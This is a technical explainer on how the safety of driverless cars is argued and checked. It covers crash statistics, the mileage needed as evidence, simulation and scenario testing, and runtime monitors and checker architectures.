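A developer might use conformal prediction to put a margin around a pedestrian's predicted path. The guarantee requires *exchangeability*, which means that shuffling the new drive in with the recorded ones would make no statistical difference. If pedestrians change their behavior in response to a new planner, the new drive differs statistically from the recorded ones and the guarantee no longer holds.

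Suppose a developer records pedestrians around a car that leaves them no extra room, and finds that 90% stay within 1 metre of their predicted paths. The developer adds a margin of 1 metre. Pedestrians notice that the car keeps its distance and step out more boldly, straying a further 40 centimetres for every metre of margin. The 1-metre margin now covers fewer than 90% of them, so the developer measures again and raises it to 1.4 metres. That changes their behaviour too, so the next margin has to be 1.56 metres, then 1.62. The margin settles at about 1.67 metres.

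If pedestrians instead strayed a further 1.2 metres for every metre of margin, the developer would need 1 metre, then 2.2, then 3.64, and the process would never settle. The car would leave more and more room until it could hardly move. (Both reaction rates are invented.)

*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) calls this a "chicken-and-egg" problem, because the margin depends on the planner and the planner depends on the margin. Its method updates the two in turn. It also uses *robust* conformal prediction, which makes the margin wide enough to cover a limited change in people's behaviour. The paper claims that, with this addition, the method has a safety guarantee even when pedestrians react.

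*Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny, 2025) also recalculates the margins repeatedly, using a mathematical model of how other road users respond. It gives probabilistic safety guarantees and the conditions under which the process converges. In the example above, the process would converge if pedestrians strayed less than one extra metre for each metre of margin.

*When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, 2026) deals with changes in the surroundings, such as denser traffic or poorer visibility. The method uses a diffusion model, a type of network that generates synthetic data, and widens the margins to allow for differences between generated and real behaviour. It remained safe under several kinds of change in the ORCA simulator. But the simulated people follow a rule for avoiding one another, and real pedestrians may not.

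These methods no longer assume that people don't react, only that their reactions stay within limits. That is progress, but a developer still has to justify the limits. Measuring reactions on the street means driving among people before the margins have settled, and simulating them requires a model of those same reactions. Reactions can also keep changing. If people in a city gradually learn that driverless taxis always give way, a margin measured in the first month could be too small a year later.

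### Two cars at a narrow gap

People also predict what the car will do, and two driverless cars may each try to predict the other. Suppose two cars approach each other on a street where parked vehicles leave a gap wide enough for only one.

If each car predicts that the other will drive on, both wait. Engineers might try to fix this by making each car also account for the other's prediction. Car A then calculates that car B will wait because B predicts that A will drive on, so A goes. But B has the same software and makes the same calculation, so both go, and they collide unless at least one brakes in time. If the engineers add another round of prediction, both cars wait again. However many rounds they add, two identical cars in identical positions will make the same choice.

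More cautious cars are more likely to wait. Suppose a car loses 3 seconds if it lets the other through and 10 seconds if both wait, and the engineers count a collision as a loss of 1,000 seconds. Going is then worthwhile only if the car estimates at least a 99% chance that the other will wait. A higher and more realistic penalty for a collision would raise that threshold closer to 100%. At first neither car's estimate is high enough, so both stop. As each observes the other standing still, its estimate rises, and two identical cars can reach 99% at the same moment and set off together.

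Random delays can break the symmetry. If each car waits a random time of up to 3 seconds and needs half a second to notice that the other has moved, they will set off too close together about 31% of the time. They can then stop and try again, and the chance of three clashes in a row is about 3%. This works between machines but is less reliable with a human driver, who may take the hesitation as an invitation to go.

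A signal helps only if both sides understand it the same way. Flashing headlights can mean "go ahead" or "I'm coming through". Slowing early and pulling to the side is clearer, and it leaves the other car room even if its driver misses the signal.

Cars that can exchange messages could use a more reliable rule. One car sends a message committing it to wait until the other has passed, and it waits whether or not the message arrives. The other car goes only if it receives the message. A lost message then causes a delay but not a collision. If both cars commit to waiting, they need a tie-breaker, such as giving priority to the car with the lower identification number.

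People settle most of these encounters by convention. In many countries, a driver whose side of the road is blocked gives way, so both drivers know what to do without guessing each other's intentions. The general rule in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety against insisting on right of way doesn't settle who goes first if both drivers hold back. But the convention works only if both cars have the same information. If vehicles are parked on both sides and each car detects only those blocking the other, each will assign itself priority.

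Each car should therefore approach slowly enough to stop within half the distance between them. If they are 40 metres apart and each can brake at 3 metres per second squared after a half-second delay, neither should exceed about 34 km/h.

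## What test driving, scenarios and simulation can prove

A developer who has dealt with every known error in the car's two models must still show that the whole vehicle does little enough harm. The most direct way is to drive it and count the crashes. This works well for minor crashes but badly for deaths, because they are too rare.

### How many miles without a death

In the United States, about 1.09 people die for every 100 million miles driven. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) states that a driverless car would have to drive 275 million miles to show with 95% confidence that it is at least that safe. The figure, from a study by RAND's Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, assumes that nobody dies during the test.

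If every mile carries the same small risk *r* of a death, the probability of driving *n* miles without one is about *e* to the power of −*rn*. For 95% confidence, a car only as safe as a human driver should have at most a 5% chance of completing the test without a death. That probability falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3, so the test needs about 3/*r* miles. At the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, that is about 275 million miles. Similarly, after *n* miles without a death, the 95% upper bound on a car's death rate is about 3/*n*.

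A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles per hour, day and night, would need about 12 and a half years to drive that far. If one person died on the way, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles. Small improvements are also much harder to show than large ones. If a car is really 20% safer than human drivers, it would need roughly 6 billion miles for an even chance of proving that it is safer at all.

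The blog Driverless Future objects that Kalra and Paddock should have counted fatal crashes instead of deaths, since one crash can kill several people. The objection is correct, because deaths in the same car aren't independent, but counting crashes makes the test longer. With the blog's figures of 35,091 deaths in 32,166 crashes, the human rate of fatal crashes is about 8% lower than the rate of deaths, so the car would have to drive about 300 million miles.

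Injuries are much more common. RAND gives 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without one would be enough. For minor collisions, *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) considered 6.1 million miles sufficient to detect moderate to large differences.

### What the developer knew before the test

Kalra and Paddock's calculation doesn't account for good engineering. Bayesian inference does, by combining the miles driven with the developer's prior confidence, expressed as starting probabilities for the possible death rates. But a developer can easily make these probabilities too optimistic without meaning to.

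Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, used conservative Bayesian inference to reduce this risk. The developer states only the prior beliefs it can defend. Many sets of starting probabilities fit those beliefs, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable result.

Suppose the developer's design work and earlier tests justify 90% confidence that its car is at least 100 times safer than a human driver. In the worst case that fits this statement, there is a 90% chance that the car is exactly 100 times safer and a 10% chance that it is very slightly worse than a human driver. The safer car would have a 99% chance of driving 69 million miles without a death, and the worse car would have a 47% chance. If the car drives that far without a death, the probability that it is the safer one rises to 0.9 × 0.99 / (0.9 × 0.99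 + 0.1 × 0.47), or 95%.

| Confidence before the test | Miles without a death needed for 95% |
|---|---|
| 90% | 69 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 10% | 476 million |

Strong prior evidence therefore cuts the test to a quarter of its length, but weak evidence does not shorten it. Zhao and colleagues also find a substantial advantage if the design supports a strong expectation of safety before road testing. But one death in those 69 million miles would reduce the 95% to 15% or less, because a car that safe would almost never kill anyone so soon.

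Both calculations also assume that the car stays the same throughout the test, but developers update the software often. Driving the previous version for any number of miles could not have shown that Waymo's August 2025 release would lead some cars to pass stopped school buses.

A developer can carry over old evidence only if it can argue that the update made nothing worse. Suppose it is 95% confident that the old version was safe enough and 95% confident that the new one is no less safe. Its confidence that the new version is safe enough is then guaranteed to be only at least 90%, since either belief could be wrong. After ten such updates, the guaranteed minimum falls to 45%.

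Another approach is to study the trend across software updates. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) fitted models of software improvement to 51 months of Waymo's records of test drivers taking over from the car. They concluded that such models could help developers plan tests if the predictions are checked and recalibrated. However, the records count takeovers rather than crashes, and an update could still make the car less safe even if takeovers had been falling.

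### What the crash comparisons show

Waymo is the only driverless company that publishes enough mileage for outsiders to calculate its crash rates. Its staff wrote the main peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covers 56.7 million miles. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), the study sorted crashes into eleven types and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Kusano and colleagues' earlier study, covering 7.1 million miles, found 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury and 55% fewer police-reported crashes than for human drivers.

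Two newer studies give more detail. *Rise of the machines* is by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), who have submitted it to a journal. It is independent of Waymo except that it uses the company's mileage, though Teoh and Kidd have also written guidelines for such studies with Waymo staff. *Do time of day and day of week matter* is by Waymo's own researchers, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues.

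| Study | Driverless miles | Outcome | Waymo's rate against human drivers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues | 50 million, to December 2024 | Crashes a person would report to police | 68% lower | 60% to 75% lower |
| | | Crashes with an injury | 81% lower | 68% to 89% lower |
| Scanlon and colleagues | 127 million, to September 2025 | Crashes with an injury | 82% lower | 77% to 88% lower |
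| | | Crashes in which an airbag inflated | 86% lower | 80% to 93% lower |
| | | Crashes with a serious or fatal injury | 90% lower | 78% to 100% lower |

Waymo also updates its figures online. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, with 82% fewer injury crashes than its benchmark for human drivers and 95% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injury. Waymo's cars had 3 of these serious or fatal crashes, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers over the same distance.

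Comparing driverless cars fairly with human drivers takes a lot of work. Companies must report scratches that most drivers would never mention to the police, so Teoh and colleagues read the description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it. This left 64 of the 372 crashes involving driverless Waymo cars, compared with about 203 expected at the human rate. If they had counted all 372, Waymo's cars would have looked nearly twice as dangerous as human drivers.

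Jalopnik's *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers* criticises the study for the size of its data sets and the amount of cleaning they needed. For example, it notes that the researchers usually excluded a crash if somebody complained of pain but left the scene. The researchers acknowledge that these judgements are subjective, but they checked them against police involvement, which the reports mentioned for 16% of the excluded crashes and 68% of the clearly reportable ones. If the 16% also holds for Waymo's excluded crashes, and all of the ones with police involvement belong in the count, Waymo's count rises from 64 to about 113. That would be 44% below the human figure instead of 68% below, so the criticism weakens the result but doesn't overturn it.

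Waymo's measured advantage over human drivers also depends on the benchmark. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues uses 1.27. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most and adds an allowance for unreported crashes. The IIHS study uses police-reported crashes from a wider area that includes Oakland. Waymo's injury crash rate is 90% lower than the human rate in its own comparison and 76% lower in the IIHS study, though the two cover different periods. Scanlon and colleagues found that human crash rates are highest after midnight, when Waymo does a disproportionate share of its driving, so a benchmark that ignores the time of day probably understates Waymo's advantage.

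Another objection is that a robotaxi often has nobody in it to injure. In the IIHS data, 31 of the 64 cars were empty. Waymo replies that its injury counts include people outside the car, and that airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside. The reduction in airbag crashes is about as large as the reduction in injury crashes, so empty cars can't explain most of the difference.

These studies also compare Waymo's cars with the average driver, not with a careful and competent one. Waymo says nobody can calculate a crash rate for unimpaired, attentive drivers because there isn't good enough data on how far they drive.

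The figures are also limited in what they cover. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have reservations because the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that safety advocates call the data incomplete. Crash counts do leave out harms such as a delayed ambulance. Waymo also combines the miles from all its software releases, because splitting them would leave too few for each release.

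None of this evidence automatically applies to another company. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found that Cruise's driverless cars in San Francisco had a higher crash rate than Waymo's. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* covers every company that reports crashes, but it lacks mileage data, so it can compare only the mix of crash types.

### What they cannot yet say about deaths

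Companies reported no fatal crash involving a Level 4 vehicle in the period that Teoh and colleagues studied. In the same areas, human-driven vehicles were in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's 50 million miles would have produced 1.1 fatal crashes on average, with a one in three chance of none. The lack of fatal crashes is therefore almost no evidence that Level 4 vehicles kill fewer people than human-driven ones.

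Waymo has driven 271.3 million miles, almost Kalra and Paddock's figure, but their calculation applies only if nobody dies and the car doesn't change over that distance. Human drivers would have had about six fatal crashes over the same distance at the rate in the IIHS data. A fleet with at most one fatal crash would have shown a statistically significant improvement, but two would have narrowly missed significance. Waymo does not publish deaths separately and says it has not driven enough miles to detect a significant difference.

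Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of the human drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is encouraging, especially since the software doesn't drink or speed. But the study includes only crashes that humans had, so it can't reveal new kinds that the software would cause, such as when the Cruise car moved again after it had stopped.

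### Scenario testing and the four areas

Most miles are uneventful, so developers also stage difficult situations on a test track or in simulation. ISO 21448, the standard on functional insufficiencies, sorts scenarios into four areas.

| | The car handles it safely | The car does not |
|---|---|---|
| Developers know of it | An adult uses a marked crossing in daylight | Low sun hides a pedestrian from the camera |
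| Developers do not know of it | A man on stilts crosses, and the car would stop | A truck tows a pickup at an angle, before Waymo's cars had hit one |

The developer has to shrink both areas on the right until the remaining risk meets its acceptance criteria. For known dangers, engineers can improve the design or restrict the operational design domain, then test again. They have to find unknown dangers first, through road driving, randomised simulation or deliberate attempts to make the car fail. A danger they find moves up to the known row, then left once they fix it.

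A list of scenarios covers only the top row, and even there the pass rate doesn't show how often a car will crash. Suppose a car passes 990 of 1,000 scenarios. If each of the ten it fails occurs once in 10 million miles, the car will meet one of them every million miles on average. But if even one of the ten occurs every 1,000 miles, the car is unfit for the road. Developers therefore need to know how often each scenario occurs. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) argues that this kind of testing needs a statistical basis.

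### Estimating how much is still unknown

A developer can use the *Good–Turing estimate* to estimate how often something new will turn up, even though it can't list what it has never encountered. I. J. Good published the method in 1953, having developed it from an idea of Alan Turing's. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) gives the formula, which divides the number of types seen exactly once by the total number of observations.

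If engineers sort 5,000 recorded encounters into types, such as "adult crossing at a junction" or "cyclist passing on the right", and 50 of the types occur only once, then an estimated 50 / 5,000, or 1%, of future encounters will be of a type not yet seen. The estimate comes from treating one recorded encounter, chosen at random, as the next one. Its type is missing from the other 4,999 only if that type occurred once, and the chance of that is 50 in 5,000.

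This depends on several assumptions:

- The encounters are independent. If one street festival supplied 30 of the 50 rare types, the estimate describes that afternoon more than the city.
- Future encounters come from the same mix of places and conditions. Data from Phoenix can't give an estimate for a snowy city.
- The engineers choose sensible types. If they separate pedestrians by the colour of their coats, far more types will occur only once, and the estimate will rise although the street hasn't changed.

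The estimate also has a margin of error. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that its worst-case squared error is about 0.62 divided by the number of observations. For 5,000 encounters, this gives a typical error of about 1.1 percentage points in the worst case, which is larger than the 1% estimate itself. The error should be much smaller when so few types occur only once, but the developer has to justify that claim.

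The estimate doesn't separate the two areas in the bottom row either, since a new type of encounter may be harmless. It also counts a type as known after a single example, which is hardly enough to train or test a detector. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the method to estimate the share of a system's future input that will belong to types with fewer examples than a chosen minimum. The paper isn't about driving, but the same calculation would suit types of encounter that a car has rarely recorded, such as people in dinosaur costumes if it has only two examples.

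### The heavy-tail objection

Many developers plan to test-drive their vehicles and fix the surprises they find until few remain. Philip Koopman argues that this may not work if the surprises have a *heavy tail*, meaning that a large share come from a huge number of very rare types.

Suppose a driverless car meets a surprise once every 100,000 miles in each of two cities. In the first city there are ten types of surprise, each occurring once in a million miles. In the second there are 100,000 types, each occurring once in 10 billion miles. After 10 million miles, a developer will have seen about 100 surprises in either city. In the first, the developer will almost certainly have seen all ten types, and fixing them removes the problem. In the second, nearly all the 100 surprises will be different. Fixing them all removes about 0.1% of the risk, and the developer will see about 100 more in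 the next 10 million miles.

A developer can use the Good–Turing estimate to tell which city it is in, because almost every surprise in the second city occurs only once, but the estimate can't fix the problem. Koopman's objection is strongest against a developer who adds a special rule for each surprise. A car that slows down whenever something moves in a way it did not predict may cope with thousands of rare types without a rule for each, if it notices in time. Nobody knows how heavy the tail is on real streets, so a safety case that relies on finding and fixing surprises should include evidence that new types are appearing less often.

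### Three kinds of simulation

A simulator can produce a larger number of dangerous encounters in one night than a fleet meets in a year, but their value as evidence depends on how the other simulated road users behave.

In a *replayed log*, the other road users repeat the movements that a real car recorded. These movements are realistic, but nobody reacts to the software under test. If the new version brakes earlier than the old one did, the recorded car behind will drive into the test vehicle, although a real driver would probably have slowed down.

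*Reactive* road users are controlled by rules or a trained network, so they can respond to the vehicle being tested. *TeraSim* (2025) used simulated traffic with these road users to test the planner of Autoware, an open-source driving system. In about 6,000 runs, the planner crashed once every 240 miles, more than 2,000 times as often as an average human driver. The simulator gave the planner the position of every object, so the rate excludes any crashes that poor perception would cause. The paper presents the result as validation of TeraSim's ability to estimate crash rates, but validation would require comparing the simulated rate with Autoware's crash rate on real roads. The result is better evidence that the simulator can find failures, which engineers can then examine one by one.

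A *learned world model* is a neural network that generates what happens next, often as camera images, from the scene so far and the car's actions. Engineers can use it to test the whole system, including an end-to-end network, without building each street by hand. But it is trained on recordings that contain very few crashes, so its output just after a collision may look convincing and be wrong.

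### When the simulator repeats the car's mistake

Simulation can't reveal a mistake that the simulator shares with the car. Uber's software did not expect pedestrians to cross away from a crosswalk. If its engineers had made simulated pedestrians cross only at crosswalks, the car could have passed a million runs without the mistake showing. The car and the simulator can also share a mistake that nobody wrote as a rule, if a developer trains the car's predictor and the simulated pedestrians on the same recordings.

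The same applies to the car's model of itself. Suppose the planner and the simulator both use a maximum braking deceleration of 6 metres per second squared, but the car's worn brakes can reach only 4. A child steps out 20 metres ahead of the car, which is travelling at 50 km/h and brakes at once. The simulated car stops after 16 metres every time, but the real car hits the child at about 21 km/h.

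Running more simulations doesn't correct errors in the simulator's assumptions. Applying the 3/*n* formula to a billion crash-free simulated miles gives a very low upper bound on the crash rate, but only for the simulated world. It would be better to vary the assumptions, for example by testing braking decelerations from 3 to 7 metres per second squared, and to have a separate team build the simulated pedestrians from different data. Neither step guarantees that the assumptions tested include the correct ones.

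### Checking a simulator against reality

The EU's 2022 approval rules require manufacturers who rely on simulation to show that it is credible. Engineers usually check the simulator's parts first. They brake a real car on a track, repeat the stop in the simulator and compare the distances, then do the same for steering and sensors. To check the simulated traffic, they compare its speeds, gaps and near misses with recordings of real traffic that they did not use to build the simulator. A simulator that models human drivers should also produce about as many crashes as human drivers have.

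They can then stage whole encounters on a track, with a dummy for the pedestrian, and see whether the simulated and real cars do the same thing. If the two agree in all 100 randomly sampled encounters, then by the 3/*n* formula they could still disagree in up to 3% of encounters of that kind. A dummy on rails also can't show how a real person would react to the car.

The last check comes after release, when the developer can compare the crashes it predicted with the ones that happen. Waymo describes its road results as validation of its process for approving software. That is fair for injury crashes, because Waymo has had well over a hundred of them. Checking a prediction about deaths would take hundreds of millions of miles, and the developer will have changed the software many times by then.

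## Checking the safety case while the machine is running

A safety case describes a car and its surroundings as they were when engineers finished their tests. After that, sensors drift, developers replace software and cities rebuild junctions. The UN rules will require manufacturers to monitor vehicles in service, but someone still has to decide what to measure and how to respond.

### Self-certification

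In *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems* (2018), Fisher, Collins and colleagues proposed that the machine should do part of this checking. They use *self-certification* to mean that a machine assesses whether it is still within the bounds for which a regulator certified it, not that it issues itself a new certificate. If it is leaving those bounds, it acts to keep the problem from getting worse.

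In their design, a central decision-making program uses four models:

- The *self-model* describes the machine's components, how they fit together and how each should behave.
- The *safety model* contains the limits and assumptions from the safety case.
- The *task model* contains the machine's goals, jobs and schedule.
- The *interaction model* sets out how the machine communicates with people and what it has to tell them.

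In one example, a sensor that should send 20 updates a second drops to 10. The self-model includes the expected rate, so the program can infer that the sensor has malfunctioned. It can then alert the operator, change the mission, ignore the sensor or rely on other sensors.

The car uses its other models to choose what to do. Suppose it needs five updates to confirm that it has detected a pedestrian. That takes a quarter of a second at the normal update rate and half a second at the lower rate, so at 50 km/h the car travels about 3.5 metres further before it brakes. Suppose also that it brakes at 3 metres per second squared and, before the fault, could only just stop within the maximum distance set in the safety model. It now has to slow to about 47 km/h to stay within that distance. The car uses the task model to check whether it can still finish its trip on time, and the interaction model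 to check whether it has to report the fault.

It is harder to detect a sensor that sends 20 updates a second but has lost its calibration and sends wrong data. Fisher and colleagues suggest that the self-model could also describe what the data should look like. This would catch absurd readings, but it probably wouldn't catch a camera that a bump has turned by two degrees. The images would look normal, but the car would place a pedestrian 40 metres away about 1.4 metres to one side of her real position. To detect the error, the car needs an independent measurement, such as her position from the lidar, and even then a disagreement doesn't show which sensor is wrong.

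Their longest example is a drone that must report its status every second. Its self-model contains the rule that the antenna works if and only if the drone can both send and receive. When the antenna is damaged, a monitor infers that the drone can't send and so has broken the reporting requirement. But the rule implies only that the drone can't send or can't receive. Fisher and colleagues allow for this, because the decision-making program may find that only reception has failed and let the drone continue. In the worst case, the drone makes an emergency landing.

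The paper proposes an architecture but doesn't test it on a machine. Fisher and colleagues expected to write the first monitors by hand because safety cases are large, informal documents, and software can't easily extract rules from them.

### Following one claim into service

*Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems* (Hawkins and Ryan Conmy, 2023) offers a systematic way to derive monitors from a safety case. Engineers ask what could happen in service to defeat each claim, piece of evidence and assumption. For each possible defeater, they decide what to monitor and what result should trigger a response. The table gives some of the paper's examples for a car's object detector.

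| Possible defeater | What to monitor | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| The detector does worse than in tests | Missed pedestrians across the fleet | The rate per 1,000 miles exceeds the test rate by 10% |
| The surroundings differ from the test data | Light levels, surfaces and colours in camera images | Images fall outside the range tested |
| The camera loses calibration | Time since the last calibration | More than six months |
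| Somebody has changed the software | Version number | The car is running an unapproved version |

The rate of missed pedestrians is a *safety performance indicator*, a measurement used to check, during operation, whether a claim in the safety case still holds. UL 4600 includes such indicators, and Philip Koopman has promoted their use. Unlike ordinary performance figures, such as the average waiting time for a taxi, these indicators have thresholds tied to particular safety claims. Crossing a threshold casts doubt on the claim even if nobody has been hurt.

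Suppose the claim is that the detector meets its safety requirement, which, in this invented example, allows 10 missed pedestrians per 1,000 miles. If the detector missed 5 per 1,000 miles in tests, the trigger is 5.5. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy deliberately set the trigger below the required limit to give the operator a chance to investigate before the detector exceeds it.

The operator needs many miles of data to use this trigger. A detector that still misses 5 pedestrians per 1,000 miles on average will miss 6 or more in about 38% of 1,000-mile stretches by chance. Over 100,000 miles, the probability of a false trigger falls to about 1%. A fleet of 100 cars that each drive 200 miles a day would cover that distance in five days.

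A car can't count the people it fails to detect, but engineers could count some of them by re-examining recordings with slower, more accurate software, or by looking for people whom the lidar detected and the camera didn't. Neither method would find somebody whom every sensor missed.

If the rate reaches 6, the operator works out which parts of the safety case depend on the claim. Unless there is a good rebuttal, for example that the lidar detected everyone the camera missed, the operator has to act. If most of the misses happened after dark in one district, it could keep the cars out of that district at night and add this restriction to the top claim until the developer fixes the detector. In an extreme case it would ground the fleet. Confirmation bias is a risk here too, because an operator that wants to keep its cars running may accept a weak rebuttal.

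Five days is fast enough to catch a gradual decline but far too slow for a lidar that fails during a trip. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy also list this failure. The car itself has to respond to it immediately, by slowing down or going to a minimal risk condition.

### Dynamic assurance cases

A *dynamic assurance case* updates parts of its argument while the machine runs. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy report that Asaadi, Denney and colleagues proposed in 2020 that monitors should measure how confident the developer can be in a property at any given moment. The property might be that a car will stay within half a metre of the centre of its lane for the next ten seconds. The software might calculate that this has a 99.99% probability in good conditions and 98% when the positioning signal is weak, and slow the car whenever the probability is below 99.9%.

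*ACCESS* (2024), a method for building assurance cases, makes checking the case while the machine is running an optional step. Engineers choose which parts of the case to connect to live data, and software then re-evaluates those parts automatically. Schneider et al. give the machine less to do. Engineers certify a set of conditional guarantees before release, and the machine checks only whether the conditions hold. For example, a lorry might be allowed to follow another closely only while it receives the other's braking data.

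Recalculating the safety case while the machine is running covers only what engineers put into the argument. Like Cruise's monitoring, it would not respond to a person trapped under the car if nobody had planned for that.

### A simple checker for a complex controller

A monitor is most useful if it can intervene. In a common design, a complex controller plans the car's movements and a much simpler checker tests each plan against a few rules, such as that the car must be able to stop within the clear road ahead. If a plan breaks a rule, the checker overrides the controller and brakes. Assessors can then concentrate on the checker, which is small enough to analyse thoroughly.

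Suppose the controller makes a dangerous mistake in 1 situation in 10,000, and the checker fails in 1 in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both fail in 1 situation in 10 million. But some situations are hard for both. Suppose all the failures of both occur in the hardest 1% of situations, perhaps those with low sun. Within that 1%, the controller fails in 1 situation in 100 and the checker in 1 in 10. Even if their failures are independent there, both fail in 1 situation in 100,000 overall, which is 100 times the rate calculated above.

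| How the failures are related | Both fail |
|---|---|
| Independent | 1 in 10,000,000 |
| Only in the hardest 1% of situations, and independent there | 1 in 100,000 |
| The checker fails whenever the controller does | 1 in 10,000 |

In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) cite experiments showing that separately developed programs can't be assumed to fail independently. A second program often helps, but it is hard to show how much in a particular system.

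They found a different pair of probabilities that engineers can multiply. Their example is Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim that it has no faults. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, and might have no design faults at all. They call a system like the secondary one *possibly perfect*, where "perfect" means that its design will never cause a critical failure, however long it runs.

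Littlewood and Rushby therefore use the probability that the checker contains a fault, instead of its failure rate. A hard situation may expose a fault in the checker but can't create one. Once the two probabilities are known, whether the controller fails in a given situation is independent of whether the checker is faulty. If the controller fails in 1 situation in 10,000 and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the checker is faulty, the chance that both fail is at most 1 in 10 million. The real figure may be lower, because the calculation assumes that a faulty checker fails every time the controller does.

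To justify the 1 in 1,000 figure, the developer has to be 99.9% confident that the checker has no critical design fault. The evidence might include a precise specification, a mathematical proof that the software meets it, and tests that produced no failures. If the evidence supports only 90% confidence, the bound rises to 1 in 100,000.

Doubts about the two numbers may also be linked, for instance if the same people misunderstood a hazard when they designed both parts. Suppose an assessor thinks it equally likely that both probabilities are a tenth of their stated values or that both are 1.9 times those values. The averages still equal the stated values, but the bound rises to about 1 in 5.5 million. Littlewood and Rushby show how to calculate a cautious bound that allows for such links. The developer has to analyse needless interventions separately.

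### Checkers that need learned perception

The argument is strongest when the checker can measure what it needs with simple methods. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) give the example of a drone that must stay inside a set area. A conventional navigation system can detect that the drone is leaving, and a conventional guidance system can bring it back. They call such a machine *assuredly guarded*, because the checker uses no learned components.

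A car's checker also needs the locations of people, which usually come from a learned detector. If the detector misses a pedestrian, the checker may approve a plan that would hit her. Even if the checker's rules are perfect, nobody can credibly claim that its information about the street is perfect too. Bloomfield and Rushby call this arrangement *unassuredly guarded*.

The developer could instead build the checker from radar and an emergency brake, with no learned components. But it would intervene late and abruptly, and it wouldn't cover every danger. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which current emergency braking systems did nothing to prevent sideways collisions at intersections. If such a checker worked perfectly but could detect only 60% of the controller's dangerous mistakes, it would reduce the rate of uncorrected mistakes from 1 in 10,000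 to 1 in 25,000. More proof that the checker works perfectly couldn't reduce that rate further.

Bloomfield and Rushby favour several layers of protection. They put a safety system between the controller and the conventional backup, using additional learned perception trained differently from the controller's. If the controller classifies an object in the road as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it, the safety system might change lanes early, whereas the backup would brake hard at the last moment. The safety system only has to make emergency braking rare enough for people to tolerate, so it doesn't have to be perfect.

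They also suggest giving the car several conventional backups for different conditions, such as radar with emergency braking in traffic and longer-range cameras with speed control on fast roads. This would cover more dangers, but the car would need another reliable component to choose the right backup.

### The Connected Dependability Cage

*Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) describes two monitors for a car's learned perception. The Function Monitor compares the objects that different networks detect within a zone around the car that changes with speed and steering. It flags cases where the networks' outputs differ too much on an object's type, distance or size. The Anomaly Monitor checks for images unlike the training data, a form of out-of-distribution detection.

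The researchers tested both on a Volkswagen ID.3 in a car park in Clausthal-Zellerfeld, Germany. To test the Function Monitor, they stuck a poster of a car on a box and put the box in the road. The camera network classified it as a truck, and the lidar network did not report a vehicle. The monitor detected the mismatch and the ID.3 made an emergency stop.

In the Anomaly Monitor's test, a person lay in the car's path. The monitor flagged the unfamiliar posture, the car stopped, and the system recorded the scene. After the researchers retrained the perception network on the recording, the network recognised the person, the monitor raised no flag, and the car made no emergency stop.

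The design is meant to exclude any network that disagrees with the majority, but this test used only two networks. When two disagree, there is no majority, so the car can only treat both as doubtful. The car stopped, which was reasonable in an empty car park but would be less so on a busy road.

After retraining, the monitor no longer flagged the scene. This shows that the scene had become familiar, but not that the car would now stop for the person without the monitor's help. Testing the same scene again also does not show that the network would recognise a different person lying in a different position.

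Aslam and colleagues describe the tests as qualitative and report no rates of missed dangers or false alarms. They also haven't tested the planned switch to a fallback without learned components. The fallback would group lidar points and match them to simple shapes, such as cylinders for pedestrians, but a person lying in the road may not match.

### EvoEye

In *EvoEye*, Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026) built a collision monitor, a small neural network with about 25,000 parameters that reads the messages from a car's perception, prediction, planning and control software. It uses the latest five sets of messages, which cover about a quarter of a second, to estimate the risk of a collision in the next three seconds.

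The monitor was tested on Apollo, Baidu's driving software, in simulations of vehicles cutting in on a highway and of crossing an intersection where other vehicles turn and merge. Before any further training, it raised an alarm in all 25 highway runs that ended in a collision and in 98 of the 99 such runs at the intersection. The median warning time was 4.2 seconds on the highway and 2.8 seconds at the intersection, and each calculation took about 2.5 milliseconds.

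False alarms are a bigger problem. Cheng and colleagues set one alarm threshold to give false alarms in about 5% of safe frames, and a stricter one to give them in about 1%. The simulation has 20 frames a second, so a 5% rate averages about one false alarm a second. The table shows how many runs contained at least one alarm, calculated from the published precision and recall.

| | Highway | Intersection |
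|---|---|---|
| 5% threshold: runs with a collision | 25 of 25 | 98 of 99 |
| 5% threshold: runs without one | 42 of 50 | 26 of 33 |
| 1% threshold: runs with a collision | 21 of 25 | 64 of 99 |
| 1% threshold: runs without one | 30 of 50 | 4 of 33 |

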